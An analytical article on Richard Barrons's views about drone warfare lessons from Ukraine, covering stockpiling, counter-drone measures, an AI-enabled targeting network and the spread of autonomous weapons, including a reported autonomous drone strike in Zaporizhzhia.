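# Richard Barrons on what the war in Ukraine teaches about drones and autonomous warfare

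## Who Barrons is and the drone war he is judging

General Sir Richard Barrons is a retired British Army officer who, with two others, wrote the Strategic Defence Review, the UK government's plan for its armed forces, published in June 2025. He argues that armed forces should now build themselves around a data network that connects any sensor to any weapon. In such a force, crewed ships, tanks and aircraft fight beside uncrewed machines, some of which can find a target without a person directing each step. Drones are a large part of that force, but there is "no such thing as a silver bullet", he told the House of Lords in the Industry and Regulators Committee's *The relationship between the Government and the defence industry* (2026). Much of his evidence comes from the war in Ukraine, which Russia invaded in February 2022, but he does not want Britain to copy that war. He told MPs in 2025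 that British and NATO forces "would not fight a war like Ukraine has to fight war", the UK Defence Journal reported.

Barrons joined the Army in 1977 as an artillery officer. He served in Germany, Northern Ireland, Bosnia, Kosovo, Iraq and Afghanistan, and retired from the military in 2016 as head of Joint Forces Command, whose responsibilities included military intelligence, special forces and cyber. During the 2015 defence review, he launched an initiative called Warfare in the Information Age. He told MPs in the Defence Committee's *One-off Session on the Strategic Defence Review* (2024) that traces of it remained in the Ministry of Defence.

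He now runs Universal Defence and Security Solutions, a defence company, and co-chairs the defence and resilience group of TheCityUK, the trade association for the City of London's financial firms. He argues that private companies will supply the sensors, cloud computing and AI for his network, and that private capital should pay for more of British defence. If ministers took his advice, firms and investors of the kind he works with would gain. Barrons told the Defence Committee in 2024 that, with no career left to protect, he had "no axe to grind". Lord Robertson, the former NATO secretary-general who led the review, said at the same hearing that both of them had stood back from any involvement that might compromise them.

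When an MP suggested in July 2026 that the review team had sat independently of the ministry, Barrons replied that "we were never independent" (Defence Committee, *One-off Session on the Defence Investment Plan*, 2026). The reviewers were "external" because they came from outside, but they worked for the Prime Minister and the Defence Secretary. Ministers gave them two questions: what British defence needed for war in this century, and what a set sum of money would buy. Their terms of reference did not allow them to argue that the country needed more money sooner. Robertson defended the arrangement, saying that an independent review would have been one more think-tank report. The government accepted all 62 recommendations and then told the reviewers their work was done. They had no part in the Defence Investment Plan, the 2026 spending plan that followed.

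Barrons sounded more critical once he no longer answered to a minister. In December 2024, while the review was still under way, an MP asked whether Britain would be able to use what Ukraine had learned about autonomous weapons and electronic warfare (the jamming, deceiving and locating of an enemy's signals). Barrons replied that it would be "completely wrong" to think the British forces were not fully absorbing those lessons. In July 2026 he told the Industry and Regulators Committee that "the action so far is pretty poor" on the new partnership with industry that the review had called for. The two answers concern different things, and a year of delay also helps to explain the second.

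### Drones and jamming in Ukraine

The most common weapon in this war is the first-person view (FPV) drone, a small, cheap aircraft that usually has four rotors. Its pilot watches the view from its camera through goggles and flies it into a vehicle, a trench or a single soldier. Oleksandra Molloy, in *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, a study for the Australian Army, compares FPV drones to the infantry of Ukraine's drone force. Other small drones hover over the front and correct artillery fire, and larger ones drop bombs, lay mines or carry food and ammunition to troops that trucks can't reach.

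Long-range attack drones serve as cheap cruise missiles. Russia uses the Iranian-designed Shahed, which costs about $35,000, to attack Ukrainian cities and power stations, while Ukraine uses its own models to attack Russian oil refineries and air bases. Interceptor drones are designed to bring down other drones. Molloy puts their price at $1,000 to $5,000, compared with hundreds of thousands or even millions of dollars for an air-defence missile.

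Sea drones have let Ukraine, which has hardly any navy, sink Russian warships. James Black of the research institute RAND Europe told peers, in the International Relations and Defence Committee's *Implications of the war in Ukraine for UK defence* (2024), that drones had been among their most decisive at sea. The drones kept much of the Black Sea fleet in port, loosened the blockade on Ukrainian grain and freed troops from guarding the southern coast against a landing. Ulrike Franke of the European Council on Foreign Relations, who gave evidence with him, considered the effect on morale greater than the military effect.

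An ordinary FPV drone depends on a radio link that carries the pilot's commands one way and the camera's picture the other. A jammer transmits noise on the same frequencies. If the noise is strong enough, the drone stops receiving commands or the pilot loses the picture, and the attack usually fails. Pilots respond by changing frequency. According to Molloy, most Ukrainian and Russian FPV drones in 2023 used two bands, around 868 and 915 megahertz; by 2025 they were spread from about 300 to 1,200 megahertz, and neither side had enough jammers to cover the whole range along the front. Digital links that hop rapidly between frequencies are even harder to jam.

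A fibre-optic drone doesn't use radio, so jammers can't block its signal and direction-finders can't locate it. Commands and pictures travel as light along a glass fibre, about as thin as a hair, that the drone unreels as it flies. Serhiy Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian specialist in military radio, documented the first Russian examples on 7 March 2024, and Ukrainian units had copied them a week later. One Ukrainian manufacturer told Molloy that his firm had built such a drone in 2022, when 500 metres of cable cost $1,000. In January 2026 the typical range was 15 to 25 kilometres, and later reports mention ranges of up to 40 or 50. The spool is heavy, so the drone can carry less explosive, and the cable catches on trees. Soldiers can still shoot the drone down, often with shotguns.

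Onboard software is another way to get around jamming. The pilot or a program selects the target while the link still works, then the drone's computer tracks it in the camera image and steers the last stretch alone, so jamming at the end comes too late. The Washington think-tank CSIS estimates in *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* that autonomous navigation raises the share of drones that successfully engage a target from around 10 to 20 per cent to around 70 to 80 per cent. This measure of success is loose, because the strike only has to land within a "reasonable radius" and need not hit a chosen point on a tank.

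The scale of Ukraine's drone production is hard to verify. Molloy reports that seven Ukrainian companies made about 5,000 drones in 2022 and that more than 500 companies made 4.5 million FPV drones in 2025. In September 2025 Admiral Sir Keith Blount, then NATO's deputy supreme commander in Europe, said Ukraine had made around 800,000 drones of all kinds in 2023 and was on track to make about five million in 2025, Janes reported. Molloy gives two projections for 2026, that Ukraine could double its output if foreign money holds and that it might reach 20 million, more than four times the 2025 figure.

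Figures for drone use are less reliable. Molloy reports that Ukraine's forces used about 10,000 drones a month in 2024 and more than 200,000 a month in 2025, or over 6,500 a day. For 2026 the study gives only a figure of thousands a day. The 2024 figure is hard to believe as a total, because Franke told peers in March of that year that the war was consuming hundreds of thousands of small drones a month. Even if she was counting both armies, 10,000 would be a small fraction of what Ukraine was already building. The 2025 figure is more plausible, though it accounts for only a little over half of that year's reported output.

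Molloy cites assessments that small battlefield drones cause roughly 80 per cent of casualties and account for 60 to 70 per cent of damaged and destroyed Russian equipment. Those shares reflect which weapons Ukraine had available as well as what drones do best. Franke pointed out in 2024 that an anti-tank missile is the better weapon against a tank, but Ukrainian units often used FPV drones because they had no missiles. They were also short of artillery shells. A well-stocked army might use a different mix of weapons, so the Ukrainian figures may not apply to Britain.

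Long-range attacks have grown fastest. Molloy counts 110 Ukrainian launches in January 2024 and 7,000 by March 2026. Russia's defence ministry claimed to have shot down 9,418 Ukrainian drones in May 2026. The ministry has reasons to inflate that figure, but it is consistent with the growth Molloy found. Ukraine was stopping 92 per cent of Russia's Shahed-type drones that month, but the few that got through a large salvo did cumulative damage to Ukraine's power system.

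### What Barrons said from 2022 to 2024

Barrons held the core of his view before the invasion and read the war as confirming it. *The Future of Warfare Is Here (with General Sir Richard Barrons)* (Azhar, 2019) is an interview first broadcast in October 2019, though it looks like an early verdict on the invasion because it appeared again three weeks into it, on 16 March 2022. In his earliest substantial wartime testimony on the subject, on 19 April 2022 in the Defence Committee's *US, UK, and NATO & Russia-Ukraine Crisis* (2022), he told MPs that the government's previous defence review had rightly foreseen a transparent battlefield, precise weapons that counted for more than the vehicles carrying them, and data everywhere, and that Ukraine now echoed all three.

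Drones played a modest part in that assessment. He said nobody could move around the battlefield except under armour, "because the biggest killer remains artillery". He rejected the idea that Russia's burnt-out columns had proved the tank obsolete, since armour "ineptly deployed, has always had its day". He raised uncrewed machines when discussing Britain's future forces, and argued for them largely on cost and numbers. They are cheaper to buy, own and lose, and they need no pensions. He suggested that in a troop of four tanks, one might carry people and as many as three might be empty. When the chairman objected that an enemy need only knock out the GPS satellites, Barrons agreed without elaborating.

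At the same hearing he thought a stalemate might set in by late spring, which was too early. Ukraine carried out a very successful counter-offensive in late 2022 and, as Black told peers, both sides only found it so hard to gather enough force for a breakthrough after that.

By the spring of 2023, Barrons was talking mainly about arms production. In a long interview with RFE/RL, *British General Says Ukraine War Could Last For 'Decades'*, he said Ukraine needed longer-range artillery, tanks, air defence, aircraft and, above all, shells. The West was making about 30,000 shells a month and Ukraine was firing 6,000 a day, so a month's production lasted five days. He did not discuss drones, although Ukraine made around 800,000 of them that year, by Blount's figure. He also complained that Russia enjoyed an "enormous sanctuary" behind its border because Western governments would not help Ukraine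 strike there.

Drones began to reach that sanctuary within months. Around the start of August 2023, after they had hit a Moscow skyscraper for the second time in three days, Barrons said in Forces News' *Ukraine war approaching potential decisive turning point, former British Army general says* that Ukraine no longer treated Russia as off limits. He also thought the war might be nearing a decisive moment and that a main force of perhaps 30,000 could "maybe, just maybe" break the Russian lines, but it did not. By 26 December, he was saying in The National's *Russia heading to victory in Ukraine, says former UK senior officer* (2023) that the counter-offensive had missed even its minimum objectives, and he expected neither side to achieve anything decisive before 2025. He repeated that forecast at the turn of the year in Forces News' *Ukraine, defence reviews and more*, and it proved correct.

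Barrons's most specific remark about drones in these years also comes from the December interview. Few of the Iranian-supplied drones got through, he said, "but they do consume anti-aircraft missiles". Even a drone that is shot down helps the attacker if the missile used against it cost far more than the drone and is slow to replace.

In February 2024, two years into the war, Barrons's main lesson for the British Army was that it needed to be bigger. He said in Forces News' *Two years of all-out war in Ukraine shows size matters* that an attacker needs at least three times the defender's numbers, and that an army of 72,000 would have to grow, mainly through reserves. But he now put uncrewed machines at the centre of how that army should change, from people with equipment to a mixture of people, "unmanned systems like drones" and increasingly autonomous ones. He linked this change to conditions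 at the front, where neither side had found a way to assemble a sizeable attacking force before the enemy saw and destroyed it. He later made a similar argument to Parliament, with more about the network.

Two months later, Barrons again left drones out of his account. On 13 April, in the BBC's *Ukraine could face defeat in 2024. Here's how that might look* (2024), he warned of "a serious risk" that Ukraine would lose the war that year, citing Russia's five-to-one advantage in artillery, its surplus of men and its glide bombs. Ukraine did not lose, and what followed was closer to the outcome he had called most likely, in which Russia made gains without a breakthrough. His emphasis on artillery was not unusual at the time, as Black had told peers a month earlier that artillery and other traditional weapons were still causing most of the deaths.

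Barrons began work on the review in July 2024. Until then he had made few public remarks on drones, most of them brief. He made his fuller case, including his warning against filling warehouses with drones, mainly in testimony to Parliament in 2025 and 2026.

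## Cheap drones, countermeasures and the case against stockpiling

Barrons made his case against stockpiling cheap drones to the House of Commons Defence Committee in June 2025. Fred Thomas, an MP, had asked how long it would be before the British battlegroup in Estonia could fight with FPV drones. Barrons said it already could, then warned against reading too much into the dominance of drones in Ukraine. His argument takes up only about a dozen sentences of the committee's *Oral evidence* (2025), and he added to it in the Lords a year later.

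He said drones were about to go through the same kind of cycle as roadside bombs and the equipment for defeating them, or tanks and anti-tank missiles. The roadside bomb is the closer parallel. In Iraq and Afghanistan, Western troops jammed the radio signals that set bombs off, so the bomb-makers switched to wires and pressure plates. Russian and Ukrainian drone makers likewise got around jamming by replacing the radio link with glass fibre.

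Stored drones do not keep up with these changes. If an army had stored FPV drones in 2023, built for the two radio bands then in common use, and brought them out in 2025, they would have met jammers designed for those bands. Boris Pistorius, the German defence minister, also refuses to stockpile. He says drone technology, and counter-drone technology above all, changes within two or three months, according to Babaiev in *Germany will not stockpile drones for potential war with Russia*. Nikolaus Lang of the consultancy BCG told Euronews (2026) that drones evolve every three to six months and that those bought now would be obsolete in 12 months. In The European's *Nato 'too slow to deter Putin', warns former RAF commander*, the former commander puts Ukraine's innovation cycle at four to six weeks. The shortest figures measure how often a new version appears, but the old version may keep working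 for some time. Lang's 12 months may be a better guide for stockpiling because it estimates how long a drone stays useful.

Barrons said the last thing Britain should want was a warehouse full of ageing consumable drones, the cheap ones that an army expects to use once. He said Britain should instead be able to get them made and updated, particularly their electronic warfare equipment, "at the speed of the war you end up fighting". He put attritable drones, "the big, expensive ones you want to come back", in a separate class. An army owns fewer of those and has more reason to refit them.

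In July 2026 Barrons gave the Industry and Regulators Committee a second reason against stockpiling drones. Taskforce Kindred, the ministry's team for supplying Ukraine, can order thousands because Ukraine uses them before they have time to age. NATO, however, buys weapons to deter an attack and hopes never to fire them. Barrons concluded that NATO should hold front-line stocks, keep developing prototypes so that it knows the latest technology, and work out in advance how to get large numbers made in a crisis.

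Barrons mentioned shells alongside drones, but shells keep for many years, and he does want bigger stocks of ammunition. He told the same hearing that most countries once held about three months' supply at wartime rates, which was meant to last until industry could take over. They later let it run down to days, and in one or two cases to hours. The main reason he gives for treating drones differently is ageing, so his case depends on how fast drones age and how soon factories could deliver new ones.

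### What a stockpile would cost

*Britain only boasts enough drones to last one week of war* (Tomlinson, 2026) reports that Ukraine uses about 9,000 drones a day. At that rate, an army would need 270,000 for a 30-day supply. Assuming each drone cost £500, replacing the whole stock once would cost £135 million. If designs lasted only three months, the army would have to replace the stock four times a year, at a cost of £540 million, compared with £135 million a year if they lasted 12 months.

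Thirty days' supply is enough only if the factories are making 9,000 drones a day by day 31. If output instead rose steadily from zero to that level over 90 days, the stock would run out on about day 38, when the factories were meeting roughly two-fifths of the need. The army would have to start with 405,000 drones to avoid a gap. If the factories delivered nothing for the first 90 days, it would need 810,000, which is the old three-month ammunition rule applied to drones.

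| Production once war begins | Drones needed in stock | Yearly cost if designs last 12 months | Yearly cost if designs last three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full output from day 31 | 270,000 | £135 million | £540 million |
| Steady climb to full output over 90 days | 405,000 | £202.5 million | £810 million |
| Nothing for 90 days, then full output | 810,000 | £405 million | £1.62 billion |

The price of £500 is probably too low for the drones Britain buys. According to Defence Matters, Britain planned to spend £350 million on 100,000 drones for Ukraine, or £3,500 each, although that average may include types larger than FPV drones. *UK to supply Ukraine with 150,000 drones in $996m aid package* (Singsit, 2026) reports that a later £752 million package included 150,000 drones, so those cost at most about £5,000 each. At £3,500, a 30-day stock would cost £945 million, and replacing it every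 three months would cost nearly £3.8 billion a year. By Tomlinson's account, ministers had committed £4 billion to drones for all the armed forces over the whole Parliament. At those prices, Barrons is clearly right that Britain should not keep a month's stock up to date by replacing it every quarter.

But an army might not need to replace the whole drone. Gundbert Scherf, co-chief executive of the German drone maker Helsing, argues for mass-producing and storing the hardware while continually upgrading the software, The Defense Post reports. Scherf sells drones and would gain from large orders, but Finland's experience gives his view some support. The parts that age fast there are software, communications, navigation and protection against jamming, according to *Unprepared for Drone War?* (McNabb, 2026), which draws on a Financial Times investigation. The frame, motors and explosive are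 not on that list. If a new radio and new software cost £100 for each £500 drone (again an assumption), refreshing 270,000 drones would cost £27 million. Doing so every three months would cost £108 million a year, a fifth of the cost of full replacement. The saving would disappear if the enemy's countermeasures required a different kind of drone, such as one that carries a spool of fibre, which a software update cannot add.

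Germany has taken a position between Scherf's and Pistorius's. It is giving Helsing and its rival Stark first contracts of €269 million each, with options that could bring the total to €4.3 billion, according to DroneXL (2026). The ministry also wants an "innovation clause" to keep the drones it buys up to date, according to Table.Media's *How the Bundeswehr wants to keep its combat drones up to date* (2026). A third contract, with Rheinmetall, starts with a €300 million order and includes an option for tens of thousands of drones. According to Fiorenza's *Bundeswehr orders FV-014 loitering munition from Rheinmetall*, it was signed in April 2026, and the first deliveries are expected in the first half of 2027. A wait of around a year is much too slow for wartime production, though later batches should come faster because the drone will have passed its tests by then.

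### Who would pay for the factories

Holding few drones and relying on fast production works only if the factories exist. The Ministry of Defence wants six new munitions factories, and Barrons told the Lords that this was "really good", since Britain must be sure of getting explosives, drones and shells in a crisis. But he admitted that nobody will build a factory without knowing that someone will buy what it makes, and that a country buying only for deterrence probably won't order enough to cover the investment.

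On the figures above, a plant that can make 9,000 drones a day would replace a 270,000-drone stock in 30 days, then stand idle for 11 months if the design lasted a year. A smaller stock would give the plant even less work, so Barrons's advice to keep stocks low makes the production he relies on harder to pay for.

His remedy was for allies to order together. If, say, 15 countries agreed to buy the same product from a factory in Britain, the factory's investors would see a return. Britain would have to accept trade-offs in exchange. He suggested coordinating such orders through the Joint Expeditionary Force, a British-led group of ten northern European countries, and complained that the ministry did not use it that way.

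About 12 orders of 270,000 a year would keep the imaginary plant busy, so his idea works arithmetically, but getting countries to agree is harder. Lord Robertson told the same hearing that when he became Defence Secretary in 1997, he found two multinational projects, the Typhoon fighter and the Merlin helicopter, that had been on his deputy's desk 18 years earlier. A cheap drone is much easier to agree on than a fighter, but *EU plans to deploy anti-drone system by the end of 2026*, from the Turkish think-tank SETA, names fragmented demand as a main reason why Europe struggles to mass-produce cheap weapons. *Cost, speed and scale* (2026), from the London defence institute RUSI, reports that drone makers are still not getting the large contracts that would let them expand.

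Countries can pool money for drones when a buyer needs them immediately. The Drone Coalition, which Britain and Latvia lead, allocated about €1.8 billion for Ukraine in 2024 and planned €2.75 billion for 2025, Defence Matters reports. But Ukraine is using those drones up in a war, and Barrons's factories would need buyers in peacetime too. The British government has at least begun to shift some of its own spending from new Storm Shadow cruise missiles to cheaper, mass-produced munitions made in Britain, according to Militarnyi's *United Kingdom Redirected Funds From Storm Shadow to Low-Cost Missiles* (2026).

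Shared orders would also be hard to fill in wartime, because 15 allies that keep one factory busy in peacetime would all want far more from it at once if they went to war together. Sir Hew Strachan, a historian of war at the University of St Andrews, raised a similar worry about American supplies in the House of Commons Defence Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), saying that the United States would need its weapons for itself if it were fighting China. An agreement on shared orders would need rules for who gets the drones first, and the factory would need room to expand.

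### Counter-drone technology since June 2025

Barrons predicted in June 2025 that counter-drone technology would "reset the balance of drones in the battle", though he expected drones to remain vital. He gave no date but said this was "about to" happen. Nearly 18 months later, the evidence on long-range drones that attack cities differs from the evidence on small drones at the front.

Defenders have made real gains against long-range drones. *Defence sovereignty* (Jolly, 2026) reports that Skycutter, a British start-up, designs interceptor drones that its partner factories in Ukraine make by the hundred thousand each month. By May 2026 few of Russia's Shahed-type drones were getting through, and interceptors save the expensive missiles that Barrons had said defenders were using up on such drones. Russia has responded with larger attacks. Al Carns, a former British defence minister, told a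 summit in Riga that one recent attack involved more than 1,500 drones and missiles, the UK Defence Journal reported. Russia has also fielded a jet-powered version of the Shahed, the Geran, which is faster and so harder for an interceptor to catch. *Future wars will be won* (Mukhina, 2026) reports that Valerii Zaluzhnyi, Ukraine's former commander-in-chief, sees the jet-powered drone as proof that cheap, mass-produced technology will win future wars.

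There is little sign of a reset at the front. Jolly describes troops far behind the line who have to keep moving to avoid attack and who travel through tunnels of netting, across ground covered in fibre-optic cable. Tomlinson reports that Ukraine claims to destroy around 30,000 Russian drones a month, which may be only a tenth of the number Russia uses. Euronews puts the two armies' combined use at up to seven million a year, so if Ukraine accounts for 9,000 a day, Russia could be using about 300,000 a month. This is a rough estimate, and the Ukrainian claim may leave out drones that crash because of jamming.

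Casualty figures support the same conclusion. The Defense Post attributed roughly 70 per cent of casualties on both sides to drones after more than three years of war, and Molloy's later study cites about 80 per cent. The two numbers don't come from a single series, so they can't establish that the share has risen. But if countermeasures had reset the balance on the battlefield, the share would probably have fallen by now, and neither figure suggests that it has.

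The forecast has partly come true for long-range drones but not yet for small ones. Barrons's case against stockpiling can still hold, because stored drones go out of date whenever a countermeasure defeats their design, even if the next design gives the advantage back to the attacker, as fibre-optic drones did. The success of interceptors strengthens his case for fast production, because an interceptor is itself a cheap drone that an army must build in large numbers and keep updating.

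### Whether NATO would fight like Ukraine

Barrons also claims that NATO would not fight as Ukraine "has to", which affects how many drones Britain would need. Ukraine came to rely on FPV drones partly because it was short of other weapons, and it has never controlled the air.

NATO has far more air power. If its aircraft could break through Russia's air defences, they could attack guns, supply depots and drone crews well behind the front, and the ground war might never settle into the static lines where small drones do the most damage. Israel achieved something like this over Iran for 12 days in 2025. NATO also has more people. General Sir Nick Carter, a former head of the British armed forces, told the House of Lords International Relations and Defence Committee for its report *The implications of the war in Ukraine for the UK's ground forces* (2024) that the alliance's combined land forces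 ought to provide enough mass against many opponents. He also advised against drawing too many lessons from Ukraine too quickly.

Britain has no land border with Russia, and the review gives its navy the job of guarding the waters between Greenland, Iceland and the UK, where a drone with a range of 20 kilometres is of little use. The Army's main task is to provide a reserve corps for NATO, but it also has a battlegroup in Estonia, which borders Russia. In May 2026, British commanders rehearsed the defence of Estonia against a Russian invasion set in 2030, and Tomlinson reports that they directed simulated drone attacks on Russian air defences and tanks. Drones may help NATO gain control of the air, as well as substitute for it.

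Strachan did not dispute that NATO would want to fight differently. He told MPs in February 2026 that Britain would try to avoid a long war of attrition, but "whether we could avoid it is a rather different question". Edward Stringer, a retired air marshal who gave evidence beside him, was harsher, calling it complacent and rather arrogant for officers to say that they wouldn't fight like the Ukrainians. He accepted that future wars would not look exactly like Ukraine, and brought up Israel's campaign as an example of conventional aircraft working together with drones, cyber attacks and intelligence, but he did not see British planners thinking that way. He agreed with Barrons about storage, and said Britain should not put weapons on shelves to become obsolete in months.

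The claim about allies also has a weakness. Peter Roberts of the University of Exeter, who appeared with Carter, doubted that the forces of NATO's members could simply be added together, because its armies had become worse at sharing everything from ammunition to drinking water. Carter replied that he was counting people, and that whether they could fight together was a separate question. In June 2025 Barrons said that a mobilised NATO "massively over-faces Russia", but that one that had not mobilised and had less American support might be more vulnerable. Russia would therefore have a strong reason to attack before NATO had mobilised. Drone factories would still be starting up then, so the forces at the front would have to fight with what they already held.

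That is the best argument for building more drones now. Jesse Norman, an MP on the Defence Committee, made a version of it at the same June hearing. He thought Britain should be on more of a pre-war footing. He argued that a country can assemble, program and arm drones now, and get itself moving as an organisation, without waiting for a design that will be obsolete when it is made. Otherwise, he said, it would delay endlessly for something that never arrived. Robertson answered with the review's plans for faster buying, and Barrons did not respond to the point. Regular orders would also give factories work and soldiers practice. Keith Dear, who runs the technology company Cassi, told the February 2026 hearing that showing an industry can move quickly is central to deterrence.

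Most people in this dispute want both a stockpile and the capacity to produce more. An expert quoted by DW would keep enough drones for training and exercises and build the capacity to mass-produce the rest. Lieutenant General Mike Elviss, who commands NATO's British-led rapid reaction corps, wants both munitions stockpiles and production that can grow in wartime. Air Chief Marshal Johnny Stringer, NATO's deputy commander in Europe, said that even if the alliance began a war with a million munitions and drones, its industry would have to replace them as fast as its forces used them, according to the UK Defence Journal. The disagreement is over how big the front-line stock should be, and Barrons gave no number at either hearing.

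The British Army's stock is small by any of these standards. Tomlinson reports that it holds about 6,000 drones, enough to last a week according to the article's headline. At Ukraine's rate of use, they would last 16 hours. Carns warned in November 2026 that Britain was also falling dangerously behind in making drones, according to PoliticsHome's *The UK Is Lagging Behind 'Everyone' In Drone Production, Warns Al Carns* (2026). Britain is therefore in little danger of stockpiling too many for now, and Barrons has blamed the shortage on a lack of money. In May 2026 he said the Army could barely pay for its crewed equipment and could not afford the expendable drones it was planning to rely on, according to GB News' *Britain warned 'no money for new weapons until 2030'*. An Army source disputed this and said that significant investment was already going into buying new equipment quickly.

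## The AI-run network, autonomous weapons and human control

Barrons thinks the network that Britain's drones belong to matters more than how many drones it owns. When Lord Best asked him in July 2026 how the government should buy new technology such as drones, he told the Industry and Regulators Committee that the network came first, the mix of crewed, uncrewed and autonomous machines second, and the pairing of a few expensive weapons with many cheap ones third. Such a force would use cheap drones along with satellites, submarines, cruise missiles and cyber attacks.

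General David Petraeus, who commanded American forces in Iraq, puts more emphasis on the drones themselves. According to RUSI's *The Future of War*, a September 2026 podcast with him, uncrewed systems now account for nearly 90 per cent of Russia's killed and wounded at the front. That is a strong argument for buying drones, but it isn't an argument against the network. Attack drones work alongside others that only watch, and an FPV pilot whose drone has a short battery life has to know where to fly.

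### From sensor to weapon

The review called the network a digital targeting web. Barrons told the Defence Committee in July 2026 that he regretted the word "targeting", because commanders would also use the network to move, supply and train forces. He prefers "kill web", though that sounds even narrower.

Suppose a Russian rocket launcher parks at the edge of a wood, 60 kilometres behind the front. A satellite photographs it, an aircraft detects its radio signals, and a passer-by's phone picture of it appears online. Barrons counts satellites, aircraft and mobile phones as sensors, along with ships, vehicles and existing databases. The network sends all three reports to a database in a secure cloud, a set of protected computers that forces can reach from many places.

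Software there has to work out that the reports describe one launcher, not three. It compares the shape with pictures of known vehicles and checks maps and older records for what else is nearby. Barrons says nobody could manage this much data without AI.

The AI then ranks the launcher against the other targets on its list. If the launcher could fire within the hour, it would rank above a parked supply truck. The AI also matches the launcher to a weapon. A cruise missile might arrive soonest, a long-range drone would cost far less, and a cyber attack might cut the crew off from their orders. The choice depends on what is in range, how many weapons are left and how long the launcher is likely to stay. A person approves or rejects the attack. If it goes ahead, another sensor checks the wood to see whether it worked.

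Barrons described the stages from sensor to weapon in some detail, but he said little about the human role beyond that the AI is "supervised by clever people". He did not say whether they would approve each target or watch over a machine that approved targets itself, which would give them far less control.

Barrons thinks Britain should start by joining up the sensors, weapons, data centres and early AI tools it already has, including services from companies such as the American software firm Palantir. The resulting network must also connect with NATO allies. *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (Cole and Wilkinson, 2026) reports that an agreement signed in August 2026 lets Britain train its military AI on battlefield data from Ukraine's Avengers AI Labs. The data should help software recognise Russian equipment, but it comes from a war that Barrons says NATO would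 fight differently.

Jamming threatens any such network. Many sensors help, since a drone may still see the launcher when the satellite link is down, but reports still have to reach the database and orders still have to reach the weapon. Barrons described the web twice in July 2026 without explaining how it would keep working when an enemy attacks those links. In 2022 he had similarly raised the point about GPS satellites without following it up.

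### The machines on the network

Barrons wants to replace ships like the Royal Navy's Type 45 destroyer, which costs more than £1 billion and carries an impressive radar but, by his estimate, only about 40 missiles. It could have stopped at most about 40 of the more than 1,500 in the salvo that Carns described. Barrons expects its successor to be a group of vessels. One would have a crew, and most of the others would be uncrewed and increasingly autonomous, carrying the radar or extra missiles. An enemy would have to sink several of them to achieve what one hit on a destroyer does now. When Barrons gave this evidence, the new ships existed only as "a PowerPoint", as the MP Mike Martin put it.

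Barrons says the Navy plans to guard the North Atlantic with a "hybrid Navy" of crewed and uncrewed machines on the water, under it and in the air. Lord Robertson told peers in the International Relations and Defence Committee's *Strategic Defence Review 2025* (2025) that aircraft carriers would have aerial and undersea drones and long-range missiles as well as planes. At the same hearing, Barrons said the forces might eventually need fewer people as they acquired more machines, though not yet.

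The high-low mix applies the same thinking to weapons. The high end consists of cruise and ballistic missiles, which are specialised, very expensive and slow to make. The low end covers what most people mean by a drone, and Barrons also includes one that can fly 2,000 kilometres and uses AI to find its target over the last mile. It is quite sophisticated, but factories can mass-produce it for much less than a missile. Cheap drones also use up the defender's missiles, as Barrons noted in 2023, which helps the expensive weapons get through.

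The Army's version, 20-40-40, is 20 per cent crewed, 40 per cent attritable and 40 per cent consumable. Barrons welcomed it in July 2026 but did not tell MPs what the percentages measure. If they are shares of spending, and an attritable drone costs an assumed £350,000 against £3,500 for a consumable one, the Army would buy 100 consumable drones for every attritable one. If they are shares of the number of machines, it would buy equal numbers of each.

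The review also promised to make the Army ten times more lethal, and in June 2025 the MP Fred Thomas asked how anyone would know. In the Defence Committee's *Strategic Defence Review* (2025), Barrons answered with the example of an infantry company of about 100 people. Ten years later, he said, it should see much further and direct much more fire, from its own weapons and those it can call on, so that it can destroy ten times as much of the enemy in a fixed time. He conceded that the tenfold goal was "more an attitude" than something to refine into an equation, and said the head of the Army regarded it as a bit of a stretch.

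A rough equation, though, helps to explain why he cares so much about the network. The amount the company destroys is the number of targets it finds, multiplied by the share of them it can attack and the share of attacks that succeed. If it found two and a half times as many targets, attacked twice the share and succeeded twice as often, it would destroy ten times as much. By the CSIS estimate, onboard software alone makes an FPV drone about five times as likely to succeed, so a company already fighting with FPV drones could reach the same tenfold increase by adding the software and doubling its attacks.

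But Barrons gave no starting figure, so nobody can check progress towards a tenfold increase. He also expects every first-rate army to achieve the same increase. If Russian companies became ten times as destructive too, British companies would gain no advantage over them and would face ten times the danger.

### How much autonomy there is in Ukraine

Barrons speaks of "increasingly autonomous" machines and uses the word broadly. He calls cruise missiles autonomous weapons, although people normally choose their targets before launch. He also says driverless-car technology will let ships, aircraft and vehicles move and work together on their own. But steering a vehicle is a different task from choosing what to attack, and in Ukraine machines do much more of the steering than of the target selection.

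The CSIS study's March 2025 finding that no fully autonomous weapons were in use in Ukraine is now out of date. On 6 July 2026 Russian drones attacked a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed a 19-year-old student and two men. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of an investigation by The New York Times, explains why Ukrainian experts believe that no person chose the final target. The drones had cameras but no antennas, and none of the half-dozen in the group was transmitting. They carried Nvidia minicomputers, which cost a few hundred dollars each. The one from the fatal drone held pictures of the terrain along the route and code showing which kinds of target it had been trained to recognise.

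Ruberry (2026), in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, reports that experts think an operator programs this kind of drone to fly to a place, like a petrol station, where the software picks a target, like a propane tank. The experts believe the three Ukrainians were the first people Russia had killed with no human in the loop, meaning that nobody made the final decision to strike.

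All of this evidence comes from one side in the war. Reporters saw the wreckage of two similar drones with the minicomputers inside, but their article does not cover the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. If the experts are right about how the drone works, a person still sent it to a petrol station, where civilians were likely to be, and the software chose which part of the station to hit.

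Meduza reports that Ukraine is testing systems that select their own targets in Crimea. Nobody has reported any deaths from them. Until then, both armies' only large-scale use of machine vision was to lock on to targets that an operator had picked. "Increasingly autonomous" is therefore fair, though machines do not yet choose most of the targets.

The Zaporizhzhia drones also pose a problem for the network. Jamming gives both armies a reason to build weapons that need no radio link, but such a drone is cut off from the network once it takes off, and nobody can call it back if a bus pulls into the petrol station.

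### A thousand targets a day in Iran

Barrons's favourite example of the network at work comes from the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran in February 2026. He told both committees in July that the United States had been hitting a thousand targets a day. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) supports that number for a single 24-hour period, when Palantir's AI-enabled Maven system helped to strike more than 1,000 targets. Sustaining that rate would be harder, and would take a thousand weapons a day and the ships and aircraft to launch them, which a network cannot supply. Barrons told MPs that it would be "absolutely wrong" to model British forces on Ukraine or Iran, and he wants Britain to copy only the network.

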